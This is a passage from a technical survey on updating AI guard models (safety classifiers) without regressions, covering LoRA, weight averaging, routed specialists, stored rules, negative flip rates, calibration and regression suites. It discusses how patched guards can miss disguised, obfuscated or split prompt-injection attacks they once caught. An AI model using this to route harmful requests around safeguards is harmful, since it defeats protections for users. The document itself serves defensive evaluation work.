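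However, training only a few numbers can still affect many inputs. The term BAx is zero only for inputs that A maps to zero, and A will rarely map a real input exactly to zero. Every run in Alssum and colleagues' comparison used LoRA, including the plain fine-tuning that led to harmful answers on 66% of prompts, so LoRA alone did not prevent forgetting.

Yang and colleagues tested LoRA on guard models. Their AdaptiveGuard is a classifier with 137 million parameters, built on GPT-2. It flags a prompt as unfamiliar when its internal representation is far from those of the training prompts, and then trains on it. The method recognised 95.5% of 1,050 disguised harmful prompts as unfamiliar. However, all of those prompts were attacks. In deployment, harmless prompts can be unfamiliar too, so someone would have to label the flagged prompts before training.

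The researchers updated AdaptiveGuard on ten types of attack, with about 50 training prompts for each, and tested it on 954 ordinary prompts from the dataset they had originally trained it on. Its median F1 on these ordinary prompts was 85% after the updates and varied by no more than 0.4 points during them. The eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard, updated in the same way, had a median of 80%. For these figures, the researchers reset both models to their original state before each attack type, so the results do not show the effect of ten updates in a row.

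The five-point gap is weak evidence that AdaptiveGuard forgets less, because AdaptiveGuard had trained on the same dataset and Llama Guard may have scored lower from the start. Of the 954 prompts, 640 were harmful and 314 harmless. If F1 treats "unsafe" as the positive class, even a model that flagged every prompt would score 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314), or 80.3%.

This casts doubt on another comparison in the paper. When Yang and colleagues updated all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA, the model caught every test attack and scored 80.0% or 80.1% on the ordinary prompts after every attack type. A model that had learned to flag nearly everything would produce almost the same numbers. Such a shift is plausible because every update prompt was an attack, and a false positive rate would show whether it happened. LoRA may therefore have kept the model from flagging nearly everything,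 which would be a larger benefit than the five points of F1 it saved.

In a separate run, one copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten attack types in sequence. It caught 100% of the test attacks of each type when it trained on all the examples, and 98% on average when training on each type stopped early. Yang and colleagues conclude that it remembered earlier attacks, but they scored each type only after its own update, not after later ones. To check for forgetting, a developer would need to test all ten types again at the end, along with the ordinary prompts.

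Even a perfect score on the ordinary prompts would not show how well the model handles inputs unlike its training data. The prompts were short and in everyday language, so they could not reveal a loss of performance in long conversations, in other languages or against attacks outside the ten types covered.

### Averaging old and new weights

Another approach lets training finish and then moves the new weights part of the way back. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, used the formula

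θ = α × θ_old + (1 − α) × θ_new

where θ_old and θ_new are the old and new weights and α is a number between 0 and 1. A higher α keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. Developers can try many values without training again.

The researchers tested this on text classifiers that recognised requests to a virtual assistant, requests to a bank or the topics of news articles, but not on guard models. They added training data of the same kind as before and counted negative flips, which the table gives as a share of all test inputs.

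| Update method | Virtual assistant | Banking | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training again from the pretrained model | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Further training of the old classifier | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Further training with EWC | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Further training, then averaging | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Averaging more than halved the flips compared with training again from the pretrained model, and kept most or all of the gain in accuracy. EWC did almost as well, although it had done poorly on the chat model after maths training. It probably did better here because Schumann and colleagues trained every version on all the old data as well as the new. Their results therefore show only what averaging and EWC add to full replay.

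Averaging helps only when the new model was trained starting from the old one. A classifier retrained from the pretrained model ended up three times as far from the old weights, and mixtures of the old and retrained classifiers had low accuracy. Averaging also helped less when the update added a fourth news topic. It lowered flips from 4.2% after further training to 3.6%, which was no better than the 3.5% from retraining. The old classifier had not learned the new topic, so averaging with it made the updated model worse at recognising that topic. Adding a harm category to a guard model could cause the same problem.

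A good average may not exist, as in the toy guard model, which adds up points and flags totals above 2.5. Its patch raised all three point values by 0.6, which caught harmful requests posing as fiction but also flagged a harmless news question. Averaging makes this rise smaller. The fictional request has three features and scored 1.0 before the patch, so the model catches it only if the rise is above 0.5. The news question has one feature and scored 2.0, so the model also wrongly flags it whenever the rise is above 0.5. Every value of α therefore either misses the fictional request or keeps the false alarm. Replay would help here because it changes the direction of the update, not just its size.

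Each value of α gives a different guard model, so the developer has to test each model on old inputs and on the new attacks, which it may miss again.

### Copying old behaviour into a new base model

Averaging weights helps little when developers move to a new base model, because the old and new models' weights do not correspond. Developers can still train the new model to imitate the old one's answers. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to general language models on tasks such as choosing the most sensible ending to a passage.

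One method trains a LoRA adapter for the task on the old base model and another on the new one. It then continues training the new adapter token by token. Where the adapter predicts the next token correctly, it learns to match the new model's probabilities, and where it is wrong, it learns to match the old model's.

When Echterhoff and colleagues replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 in the ordinary way, accuracy on the passage endings rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, because 10.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong (negative flips) and slightly more changed from wrong to right. MUSCLE cut negative flips to 6.1%, about 40% fewer, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Part of the reduction may come from the higher accuracy, since every negative flip is an error and the model made fewer errors overall.

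MUSCLE helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. For an update from Microsoft's Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on the same task, negative flips rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. On maths problems, imitating the very weak Phi 1 lowered its successor's accuracy by three points. MUSCLE also does not cover updates that change how the model divides text into pieces, as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 did. A guard model built on a new base model still needs a full retest, because all its weights are different and imitation covers only the inputs in the training data.

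### Specialist classifiers behind a router

Developers can avoid retraining existing weights by giving each group of harms its own classifier. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, which combines five small versions of Qwen3Guard, each trained on one group, such as physical harm or cybersecurity. A separate router model reads each input first and chooses which of these specialists should examine it. If it chooses none, the system labels the input safe. Otherwise, the system reports every harm category the chosen specialists find.

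This brought little improvement on familiar data, where the largest version of RouteGuard had an average F1 of 71.0 across harm categories, compared with 70.5 for the best single guard model trained on the same data. On two datasets held back from training, RouteGuard was better at naming the category of harm (pooled F1 of 53.0 against 46.4) but hardly better at separating harmful from harmless inputs (66.3 against 66.1).

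RouteGuard uses a router and a separate specialist model for each group of harms. To add a group, Mo and colleagues trained a new specialist, left the others unchanged and retrained the router on a 20% sample of data from every group. They added five groups one after another, and RouteGuard retained more of its ability to name harm categories than single guard models trained on each new group in turn. But the router's sample included old data, while the single models apparently trained only on the new group each time. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of using specialists from the benefit of replay (retraining on old data).

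An unchanged specialist gives the same answer to the same input, provided that its settings also stay the same. After an expansion, the developer can run the router alone on the old test inputs and compare its choices with the previous ones:

- If the router chooses the same specialists, the old verdict stands.
- If it adds the new specialist to its earlier choices, the system may raise a false alarm but cannot lose a correct flag, because it reports whatever any specialist finds.
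- If it drops a specialist, the system may miss harm that it used to catch.

The router is the weak point because it is a trained model with shared weights and can forget like any other. If it starts to classify a type of attack as harmless, that attack will not reach any specialist, however well the specialists perform in their own tests. The developer therefore has to retest the router on every kind of input, especially unfamiliar ones.

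### Fixed weights with stored rules

A developer can also leave the whole guard model unchanged and store corrections outside it as written rules. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for guard models that decide whether an AI agent may share information or carry out an action. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, both general-purpose models prompted to act as guards.

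In tests of LiSA, users reported some of the guard model's mistakes after each simulated day, and a larger model turned the reports into general rules. One rule allowed people to share public information even if they had confidential jobs. Software also looked for groups of similar cases with opposite correct answers and wrote narrower rules for them. For each new input, LiSA retrieves the most relevant rules and adds them to the guard model's prompt. If it finds no rule that it may use, the guard model decides as it did before.

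LiSA uses a general rule only after enough evidence supports it. It models the rule's unknown accuracy with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, where s is the number of reports that support the rule and c is the number that contradict it. Before any reports arrive, this distribution treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. LiSA starts using the rule when the distribution's 5th percentile reaches 0.55, which means the rule's accuracy is at least 0.55 with 95% probability. With no contradictions, the 5th percentile is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), so four supporting reports are just too few (0.549) and five are enough (0.607). With one contradiction, a rule needs about seven supporting reports.

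This caution helped when reports were unreliable. The table gives the final F1, averaged over three sets of tests, with Gemini as the guard model. ReasoningBank is an earlier method that also writes general rules but uses them without checking the evidence.

| Method | Correct reports | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |
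| LiSA without the evidence check | 0.959 | 0.854 |

LiSA's evidence check is looser than it sounds because, when LiSA writes a general rule, it counts every mistake reported that day with the same correct answer as support, even if the mistake concerned something else. Five unrelated reports could therefore bring a new rule into use at once. The narrower rules need no minimum evidence. The wrong reports in the experiment were random, whereas real attackers could coordinate false ones. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation cannot capture reports that are biased or related to each other.

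An input keeps its old verdict if LiSA retrieves the same rules as before, or none, and the guard model's settings make its answers repeatable. However, LiSA rebuilds its collection of rules after each round of reports and may merge or replace old ones, so an update can affect more inputs than the latest reports suggest. The developer can find the affected test inputs by comparing the rules retrieved before and after the update, and should retest those inputs with the full prompt.

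### Which methods narrow what can change

Only separate specialists and stored rules limit which verdicts an update can change, and they do so only while the router or retrieval software selects the same specialists or rules as before. Replay, weight penalties, averaging and imitation of an old model make forgetting less likely, but any verdict can still change. The same is true of LoRA when the adapter is always on. If other software turns the adapter on only for certain inputs, such as those in one language, the guard model keeps its old verdicts on all other inputs. That software then needs the same testing as a router.

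An attack that an unchanged specialist missed before the update will still get through afterwards, unless another specialist or a rule catches it. Developers may therefore need to combine the approaches, for example by retraining one specialist with replay while leaving the others unchanged. The retraining can then change verdicts only on inputs that the router sends to that specialist, though it can change any of those verdicts.

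## How is a regression between two versions measured?

Even a careful update changes some verdicts, and an average score shows only whether the update fixed more errors than it introduced. To find the new errors, developers run both versions on the same labelled inputs and compare the verdicts one by one.

### A better average with a worse category

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests two versions of a guard model on 400 harmful and 600 harmless inputs.

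| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, which looks like a good update. The next table splits the same results into slices (subsets of inputs that share a property).

| Slice | Inputs | Old version right | New version right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
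|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 50 | 45 | 27 | 20 | 2 |
| Other harmful content | 350 | 265 | 305 | 4 | 44 |
| Harmless content | 600 | 540 | 548 | 6 | 14 |

Recall on self-harm has dropped from 90% to 54%. Like accuracy, the other overall measures don't reveal this drop, because total recall rises from 77.5% to 83% and the false positive rate falls from 10% to 8.7%. A developer who hadn't measured self-harm separately could still find the problem by reading the 30 inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong, since 20 of them concern self-harm.

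### Two negative flip rates

Those 30 inputs are negative flips. The 60 that went from wrong to right are positive flips. Both terms come from Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper from Amazon on image classifiers. Researchers now use two definitions of the negative flip rate:

- As a share of all inputs, it is 30 / 1,000, or 3.0%.
- As a share of the inputs that the old version got right, it is 30 / 850, or 3.5%.

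The first definition is easy to relate to accuracy, because subtracting its 3.0% from the positive flip rate of 6.0% gives the three-point gain. The second gives the chance that the new version fails on an example the old version got right.

A flip rate can be the share of all test questions whose answers went from right to wrong, or the share of previously right answers that became wrong. The two rates are close when the old version was accurate and far apart when it was not. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the second definition. When they replaced the chat model Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on a hard multiple-choice test of 3,000 questions, 365 of the 1,245 answers that had been right became wrong, although accuracy rose by two points. That is 29.3% of the previously right answers and 12.2% of all questions. Comparing flip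 rates from different papers therefore requires checking the denominator.

Less accurate models also have more room for flips, so Yan and colleagues proposed a relative rate:

relative rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

The denominator is the flip rate we would expect if the new version's errors were unrelated to which inputs the old version got right. In the example it is 0.85 × 0.12, or 10.2%, so the relative rate is 3.0 / 10.2, or 0.29. For self-harm alone the relative rate is 0.97, which means the new version's errors in that category are almost unrelated to which inputs the old version got right.

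A low flip rate is not enough reason to recommend an update. Yan and colleagues point out that a copy of the old model has a flip rate of zero but corrects none of its errors.

### Newly missed harm and newly blocked content

A negative flip means that the new version of the guard model either allows a harmful input that the old version blocked or blocks a harmless input that the old version allowed. The example has negative flips on 24 of the 400 harmful inputs (6.0%) and 6 of the 600 harmless ones (1.0%).

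Real traffic contains a far larger share of harmless content than most test sets. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are harmful, the same rates mean 6 newly missed harmful inputs and 99 newly blocked harmless ones. Wrong blocks delay and annoy users, who tend to complain to the developer. People who get a harmful request through have no reason to report it. One missed attack can also do serious damage, and attackers can repeat it once they notice that it works again. A single flip rate gives these two kinds of error equal weight.

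Makers of malware detectors have the same problem. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) counted the two kinds of flip separately. They argue that old malware stays dangerous because criminals reuse it or change it slightly. In their main experiment, they used 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, updating a small neural network every three months and testing it on past and current apps after each update.

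| Update method | Malware newly missed | Harmless apps newly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Training on new apps only | 3.17% | 0.48% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 3.38% | 0.47% |
| A-GEM | 3.46% | 0.42% |
| Replay with 200 stored apps | 2.76% | 0.36% |
| Training on all old and new apps | 1.16% | 0.23% |
| Training on new apps with a flip penalty | 1.05% | 0.13% |

The differences among the first four methods are small relative to the variation in the results. Three of these methods are standard remedies for forgetting, but they reduced flips little or not at all. Researchers usually measure forgetting as the fall in accuracy, which equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. A method can therefore reduce forgetting to zero while many verdicts still change from right to wrong.

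The flip penalty, introduced by Yan and colleagues, keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's, with extra weight on examples that the old model got right. On a second, larger collection of apps, it cut newly missed malware from 2.92% to 1.75% but also lowered total recall from 84.9% to 81.3%.

Flips were more common when an update added categories. In a harder version of the task, the model had to name the malware family and learned ten new families at each update. The highest flip rate over the series of updates was 9.8% with one method and 18.9% with A-GEM. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), on image classification, suggests a reason: each added class reduces the distance between neighbouring classes, so a slight shift in the boundary can change even a confident, correct verdict. A new harm category may have the same effect on a guard model that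 has to name the category.

### Flips without any real update

Some flips occur even when two models differ only in their random starting weights. Yan and colleagues compared two such image classifiers, which had the same design and training data. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If the old model is right and the new one wrong on half of those images, the negative flip rate is 5.2%. Replacing AlexNet, a 2012 model, with a far more accurate successor still gave a negative flip rate of 3%.

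Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in text classifiers, which are closer to guard models. They trained the language model BERT on several standard tasks, then trained it again with a different random seed. In paraphrase recognition, accuracy was 86.03% both times, but 4.17% of the verdicts went from right to wrong (negative flips). In duplicate-question detection, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but produced negative flips on 2.82% of inputs.

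These rates give a useful baseline for full retraining. A developer can retrain the old recipe with a new seed, count the verdicts that flip, and compare that count with the one from the real update. If the counts are similar, the new data probably didn't cause the flips, but users still get changed verdicts. A paired significance test can show whether a difference is larger than chance would explain.

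Xie and colleagues also reduced flips by combining the votes of five models. When the old and new versions used the same BERT design, this cut the average flip rate across seven tasks from 4.31% to 1.90%. Running five models may take too much compute when a guard model has to screen every message.

### Inputs that lose their resistance to attack

Flip rates on a fixed test set don't account for attackers, who change an input until it gets through. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) measured how an update changes a model's classification of inputs under attack. This is the closest study to a guard model's situation, although it used image classifiers.

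One study used seven published models trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. For each of 2,000 test images, a program searched for a change, within a fixed limit, that would make the old model wrong, then ran a fresh search against the new model. If the first search failed and the second succeeded, the image counted as a robustness negative flip. The flip rate is the share of all test images that met this condition.

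The researchers tried every pairing of old and new model. Where the new model was more robust on average, between about 2% and 6% of images still lost their protection. In one of these updates:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered images | 14.66% | 12.89% |
| Errors under attack | 41.55% | 40.65% |

Both averages improved, but 126 images (6.30%) that had withstood attack on the old model no longer did on the new one. The average rose slightly because another 144 became resistant, but an attacker can concentrate on the 126 that became vulnerable.

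Ordinary tests would have missed nearly all of these losses, because very few images flipped both with and without an attack. The new model usually still classified the unaltered image correctly. A guard model could likewise still flag a plainly worded request but miss disguised versions of it that it used to catch.

In the same update, the flip penalty lowered ordinary negative flips from 3.34% to 1.20%, but errors under attack rose to 66.10% and robustness negative flips rose to 26.10%. Part of these increases probably came from the extra training itself, which used only unaltered images. Patching a guard model with plainly worded examples could carry a similar risk, even though the ordinary flip rate would look excellent.

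Angioni and colleagues' own method trains the new model on attacked images and penalises it for departing from the old one on images where the old one withstood attack. The method avoided the collapse, but over ten updates it reduced robustness negative flips by an average of only 0.18 percentage points compared with swapping the models.

The numbers may not apply to guard models. Angioni and colleagues swapped in separately trained models, but a small patch that starts from the old weights should change less. A failed search for an attack does not prove that none exists, so some of the flips may be due to luck in the search. A program can limit how much each pixel changes, but no equally clear limit exists for rewording a request. Angioni and colleagues expect the same problem in malware and spam detection but did not test it there.

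The definition does carry over. Developers often check a patch by rerunning attacks that succeeded against the old version. Under this definition, those attacks can produce only positive flips, because the old version already got them wrong. To find lost robustness, developers need to rerun the attacks that failed against the old version and search afresh for attacks that succeed against the new one.

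### Can cheap signals find the flips?

Labelling thousands of inputs is expensive, so it would help if the models' own outputs could be used to choose which inputs to check. Sheng and Lu tested this on chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, not on guard models. They studied five updates within a model family, such as Llama 3 to 3.1 and Gemma 1.1 to 2, and treated the much larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a special case. Their six tests covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

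Some of the signals used only one version:

- **Confidence** is the probability that a model gives its answer.
- **Logit margin** is the gap between the raw scores of its two best options.
- **Attention entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the input.

The others compared the two versions on the same input:

- **Output divergence** is the difference between their probabilities for the possible answers.
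- **Likelihood drift** is the change in how probable a given written answer is.
- **Token divergence** is the difference between their predictions for each next word or part of a word.
- **Representation drift** is the change in the model's internal state.

Sheng and Lu measured how much adding each signal to the new model's confidence improved predictions of which correct answers would become wrong. On multiple-choice questions, confidence alone predicted this well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the larger test. Likelihood drift and token divergence helped most often on programming and harder mathematics, but the best signal varied between updates. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one. Some programming results are based on only 10 to 17 flips from correct to wrong.

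Those figures also assume that someone already knows which old answers were right. Without that knowledge, the AUROC of confidence on the larger multiple-choice test fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above guessing.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. In three trials, the signals that compared the two versions caught 27% to 31% of the negative flips. Total accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, because the old model also got some inputs wrong that the new model had right.

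Flips are easier to find when a guard model has only two labels. If its two versions disagree, one must be right and the other wrong, so every changed verdict is a positive or a negative flip. A developer can therefore run both versions on unlabelled traffic and have people label only the disagreements, which in the invented example means 90 labels instead of 1,000. This method finds every flip in that traffic, but it can't find flips on rare attacks that the traffic doesn't contain.

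### The same threshold on different scores

All these counts depend on the threshold, and a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in two versions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. If a model is 95% confident in a group of verdicts and right on 75% of them, that group's gap is 20 points.

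*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, including three successive versions of Llama Guard, on 12 public datasets. The models were generally overconfident. For three of the four models plotted, most confidence scores were above 90%. The last two rows below show the probability that each Llama Guard version gave to "unsafe" for two prompts with no real content.

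| | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calibration error, prompts | 28.5% | 22.9% | 16.1% |
| Average calibration error, answers | 22.7% | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| Probability of "unsafe" for a single space | 24.5% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| Probability of "unsafe" for the word "unsafe" | 81.8% | 16.5% | 46.9% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the first version flags the lone word "unsafe" and the later two do not. At 0.2, the first version flags a blank prompt. These versions are new models with different base models, so a small patch should shift scores less. But even a shift that leaves AUROC almost unchanged can multiply false alarms, as Shire and Kim found with probes. OpenAI's documentation for its moderation service also warns that rules based on scores may need recalibration.

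An update can improve a guard model's calibration on one kind of input and worsen it on another. From the first Llama Guard to the third, calibration error fell from 68.1% to 8.8% on one set of harmful requests but rose from 9.0% to 13.9% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. A developer who checks calibration on only one dataset could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Recalibrating the scores helps only partly. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant, which makes an overconfident model less confident without changing which label scores higher. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the first Llama Guard's average calibration error on prompts only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and left Llama Guard 3's unchanged. Better calibration also does not guarantee a stable false positive rate. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language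 Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for 5% false positives on training images gave about 6% on test images, and better probability estimates did not fix the discrepancy.

### Comparing versions at two thresholds

Because scores shift, a developer should compare versions twice, once at the deployed threshold and once at thresholds that give both the same false positive rate. Another invented example shows why:

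| | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.50 | 80% | 1% |
| New version, deployed threshold | 0.50 | 88% | 3% |
| New version, adjusted threshold | 0.71 | 78% | 1% |

At the deployed threshold, the new version seems to catch more harm, but it also triples the false positives. When both versions are held to a 1% false positive rate, the new one catches slightly less harm than the old one. The update has mostly raised scores without making the model better at telling harmful content from harmless content. An update can also lower scores, so that recall drops at the old threshold but recovers and improves somewhat at a lower one.

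Comparing the two versions at the deployed threshold shows what users will get if the developer changes nothing else. To see whether the model itself has improved, the versions need to be compared at equal false positive rates. Flips need to be counted at the threshold the developer intends to release, because changing the threshold creates some flips and removes others.

The choice of comparison can greatly change the result, as *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) shows for two different models. Iris, the paper's guard model, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, had almost the same F1 on harmful requests at their default settings, 88.8% and 88.5%. When each was limited to flagging at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek 46.6%. Ovalle and colleagues developed Iris and used their own test set, but their explanation is plausible: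 DeepSeek's scores cluster near zero and one, so a higher threshold discards many correct flags along with the false ones.

Clustered scores can make it impossible to match a target false positive rate exactly. If hundreds of harmless inputs share the same top score, the false positive rate jumps from one value to another. The developer can then report recall at the nearest achievable rates above and below the target.

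One adjusted threshold may also not suit every kind of traffic. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product, measures this by setting one threshold for 1% false positives overall and finding the threshold that would give 1% on each data source. It then reports the standard deviation of the differences between the overall threshold and the per-source ones. A developer can run this check on both versions. If the standard deviation has grown, the update has shifted scores more for some sources than for others, and a single new threshold will give some users too many false alarms or let more harm through elsewhere.

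## What belongs in a regression suite for a guard model?

Comparing two versions reveals losses only on the inputs the developer chose to test. A regression suite is a maintained collection of tests that the developer runs on every new version before release. A guard model's suite needs several kinds of test, because each finds failures that the others miss.

| Part of the suite | Failure it catches | Example test |
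|---|---|---|
| Past failures | A corrected error comes back | A chemistry homework question that an earlier version blocked |
| Held-out set for each patched threat | A later patch undoes an earlier one | 200 disguised attacks that the developer kept out of the patch's training data |
| Harmless inputs close to the boundary | The model flags a word, topic or format instead of harm | A question about killing mosquitoes |
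| General benchmarks | A broad loss of ability | A public dataset, scored by harm category |
| Meaning-preserving rewrites | The verdict depends on wording | One polite refusal phrased in 15 ways |
| Languages and long conversations | A loss in formats that the patch lacked | The same harmful request in Swahili, and late in a long chat |
| End-to-end tests | The model works but the software around it does not | A known harmful prompt sent through the live application |

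### Known failures and patched threats

When a guard model misclassifies an input in deployment, the developer can store the input with its correct label and test every later version on it. The collection should include both harmless messages the model blocked and attacks it missed, and the developer should review the labels whenever the policy changes. The developer has usually trained the new version on these cases or close copies, so it should pass nearly all of them, and passing shows only that known errors have not returned.

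Held-out sets give somewhat broader evidence. For each patch, the developer collects more examples of the threat than training needs and permanently keeps some out of training, as Ming and colleagues did with test sets for six new threats. If a later patch undoes this one, recall on its held-out set will fall.

### Harmless inputs close to the boundary

Updating a guard model with only attack examples can teach it to flag whatever the attacks have in common, such as a word or a format. Ordinary harmless traffic rarely has that feature, so the false positive rate measured on that traffic may hardly change. The suite therefore needs harmless inputs that share the feature.

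*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an application's instructions to its AI model. One of its test sets, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts containing words typical of such attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on PHTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording. WildGuard got 77.0% of them right and Llama Guard 3 got 94.8%. On datasets that mixed harmful and harmless inputs, WildGuard scored higher than Llama Guard 3 and came within 0.1 points of the best average F1. Testing only on the mixed datasets would not have shown a developer how often WildGuard blocks harmless questions.

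Matched pairs make the comparison more exact. For its Russian tests, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones from the same field, such as fascism and the history of fascism, and disguises the text of both in the same ways. Over six rounds of added training data, the share of disguised harmful prompts caught and the share of disguised harmless prompts blocked repeatedly rose or fell together. If the suite had included only the harmful prompts, some of these trade-offs would have looked like plain improvements.

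### Rewrites that should not change the verdict

CheckList, a method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020 for testing NLP models, includes invariance tests. The tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the model's verdict, then checks that the verdict stays the same. These tests need no labels because they compare the model's verdicts with each other.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) applied the idea to two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A language model rewrote chatbot answers and discarded any rewrite that it judged to have a different meaning. An answer counted as flipped if the guard model gave at least one rewrite a different verdict from the original. Fewer than 1% of the answers that the guard models had confidently called safe flipped, compared with between 36% and 75% of those they had confidently called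 unsafe.

The second range is less certain than it looks. Several of the rates are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few answers fell in that group. Some flips may also have been correct, because the filter was imperfect and one bad rewrite was enough to count an answer as flipped. Even so, one guard model gave two ordinary refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41, on opposite sides of the threshold.

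Invariance tests have to run alongside labelled ones, because a model that calls everything safe would pass every invariance test. Pinneri and Louizos saw a mild version of this problem when they trained guard models to give every rewrite of an answer the average score. Verdicts changed less often between rewrites, but scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy fell by about one point.

A more cautious training target avoided that drift. It cut Granite Guardian's average flip rate on ordinary rewrites from 27.9% to 9.1%, and accuracy rose. On styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, answers the models confidently rated unsafe flipped less often. But the flip rate for answers they confidently rated safe rose from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian and from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard. Developers who train on rewrites should therefore reserve some styles for testing.

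### Languages, long inputs and the deployed system

Tests in different languages are easiest to interpret when they contain the same requests. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 11.4% of harmful requests in its main Russian test set and 20.6% in an English one, but much of the gap may come from differences between the requests rather than a weakness in English. In four of seven pairs of English and Russian datasets, the model's recall was at least as high in English as in Russian.

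Length tests should go up to the longest input the application accepts. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers had checked that the model would run on inputs of up to about 41,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In one trial at about twice that length, it labelled a harmful request as safe.

Tests of the model alone miss faults in the surrounding software. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's published scores for chatbot replies come from tests that labelled each reply as the user's, whereas the released software labels replies as the assistant's. Only one check, on one dataset, used the labelling that customers use. An application that shortens long conversations can also cut off the policy text at the start or the message under review at the end.

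Some guard models occasionally return no verdict. Young found that Nvidia's Nemotron guard model answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. An end-to-end test sends known harmful and harmless prompts through the whole application and checks what the user receives. The developer should repeat the test with the guard model switched off to learn whether an outage blocks all traffic or lets everything through.

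### One attack type before and after a patch

The hardest part of maintaining a suite is that patching a threat changes what the test for that threat measures. Once a developer trains the model on a type of attack, even unseen attacks of that type become in-distribution.

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a small classifier on synthetic prompts. Its accuracy was 100% when the test prompts were a random sample of the same data, but that score is not very informative because 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three attack types from training and put them in the test set, accuracy was 75.5%.

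The withheld types included obfuscation, in which the attacker disguises the text of an instruction, and splitting, in which the attacker breaks the instruction into parts. Akhi then patched the classifier with 24 examples, 15 obfuscated and 9 split, all of them attacks.

| Test | Before the patch | After the patch | What the later result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining attacks of both types, plus 418 harmless prompts | 66.7% right | 96.5% right | The patch works on attacks like its examples |
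| Attacks sharing no template parts with the 24 examples, plus the same harmless prompts | 80.6% right | 97.6% right | The gain does not depend on repeated phrases |
| 50 obfuscated attacks in new formats | 23.3% caught | 96.0% caught | The gain extends to new variants of the type |
| 50 harmless prompts in the same new formats | 92.0% passed | 9.3% passed | The model now flags the format, whatever the content |

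At discovery, the classifier caught 18.2% of 300 obfuscated attacks, which measured its recall on an unfamiliar attack type. The results after the patch don't measure that. They support the narrower claim that the classifier now catches obfuscated and split attacks, and the last row shows that it also wrongly flags more harmless prompts in the same formats.

Akhi would need another attack type still absent from training to draw conclusions about how the patched classifier handles unfamiliar attacks. Attacks in other languages met that condition, but there were only eight, so a single prompt changes recall by 12.5 points. Synthetic prompts may also be a poor guide to real ones. Before the patch, the classifier caught only 22.2% of 60 human-written attacks.

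High recall on a new attack type can also hide a shortcut the model has already learned. ProtectAI v2, a published detector that Akhi ran without further training, caught all 300 obfuscated attacks but also flagged 88% of the harmless prompts in obfuscated formats.

A correction to the training data can have the same effect as a patch. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of harmful requests that used one kind of disguise. The programs that generated the training and test data had used slightly different characters for that disguise. After the developers made the two programs match and rebalanced the training data, the model missed 12.5%. The model may well have improved, but the test no longer contained unfamiliar characters.

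### Testing a patch on unseen variants

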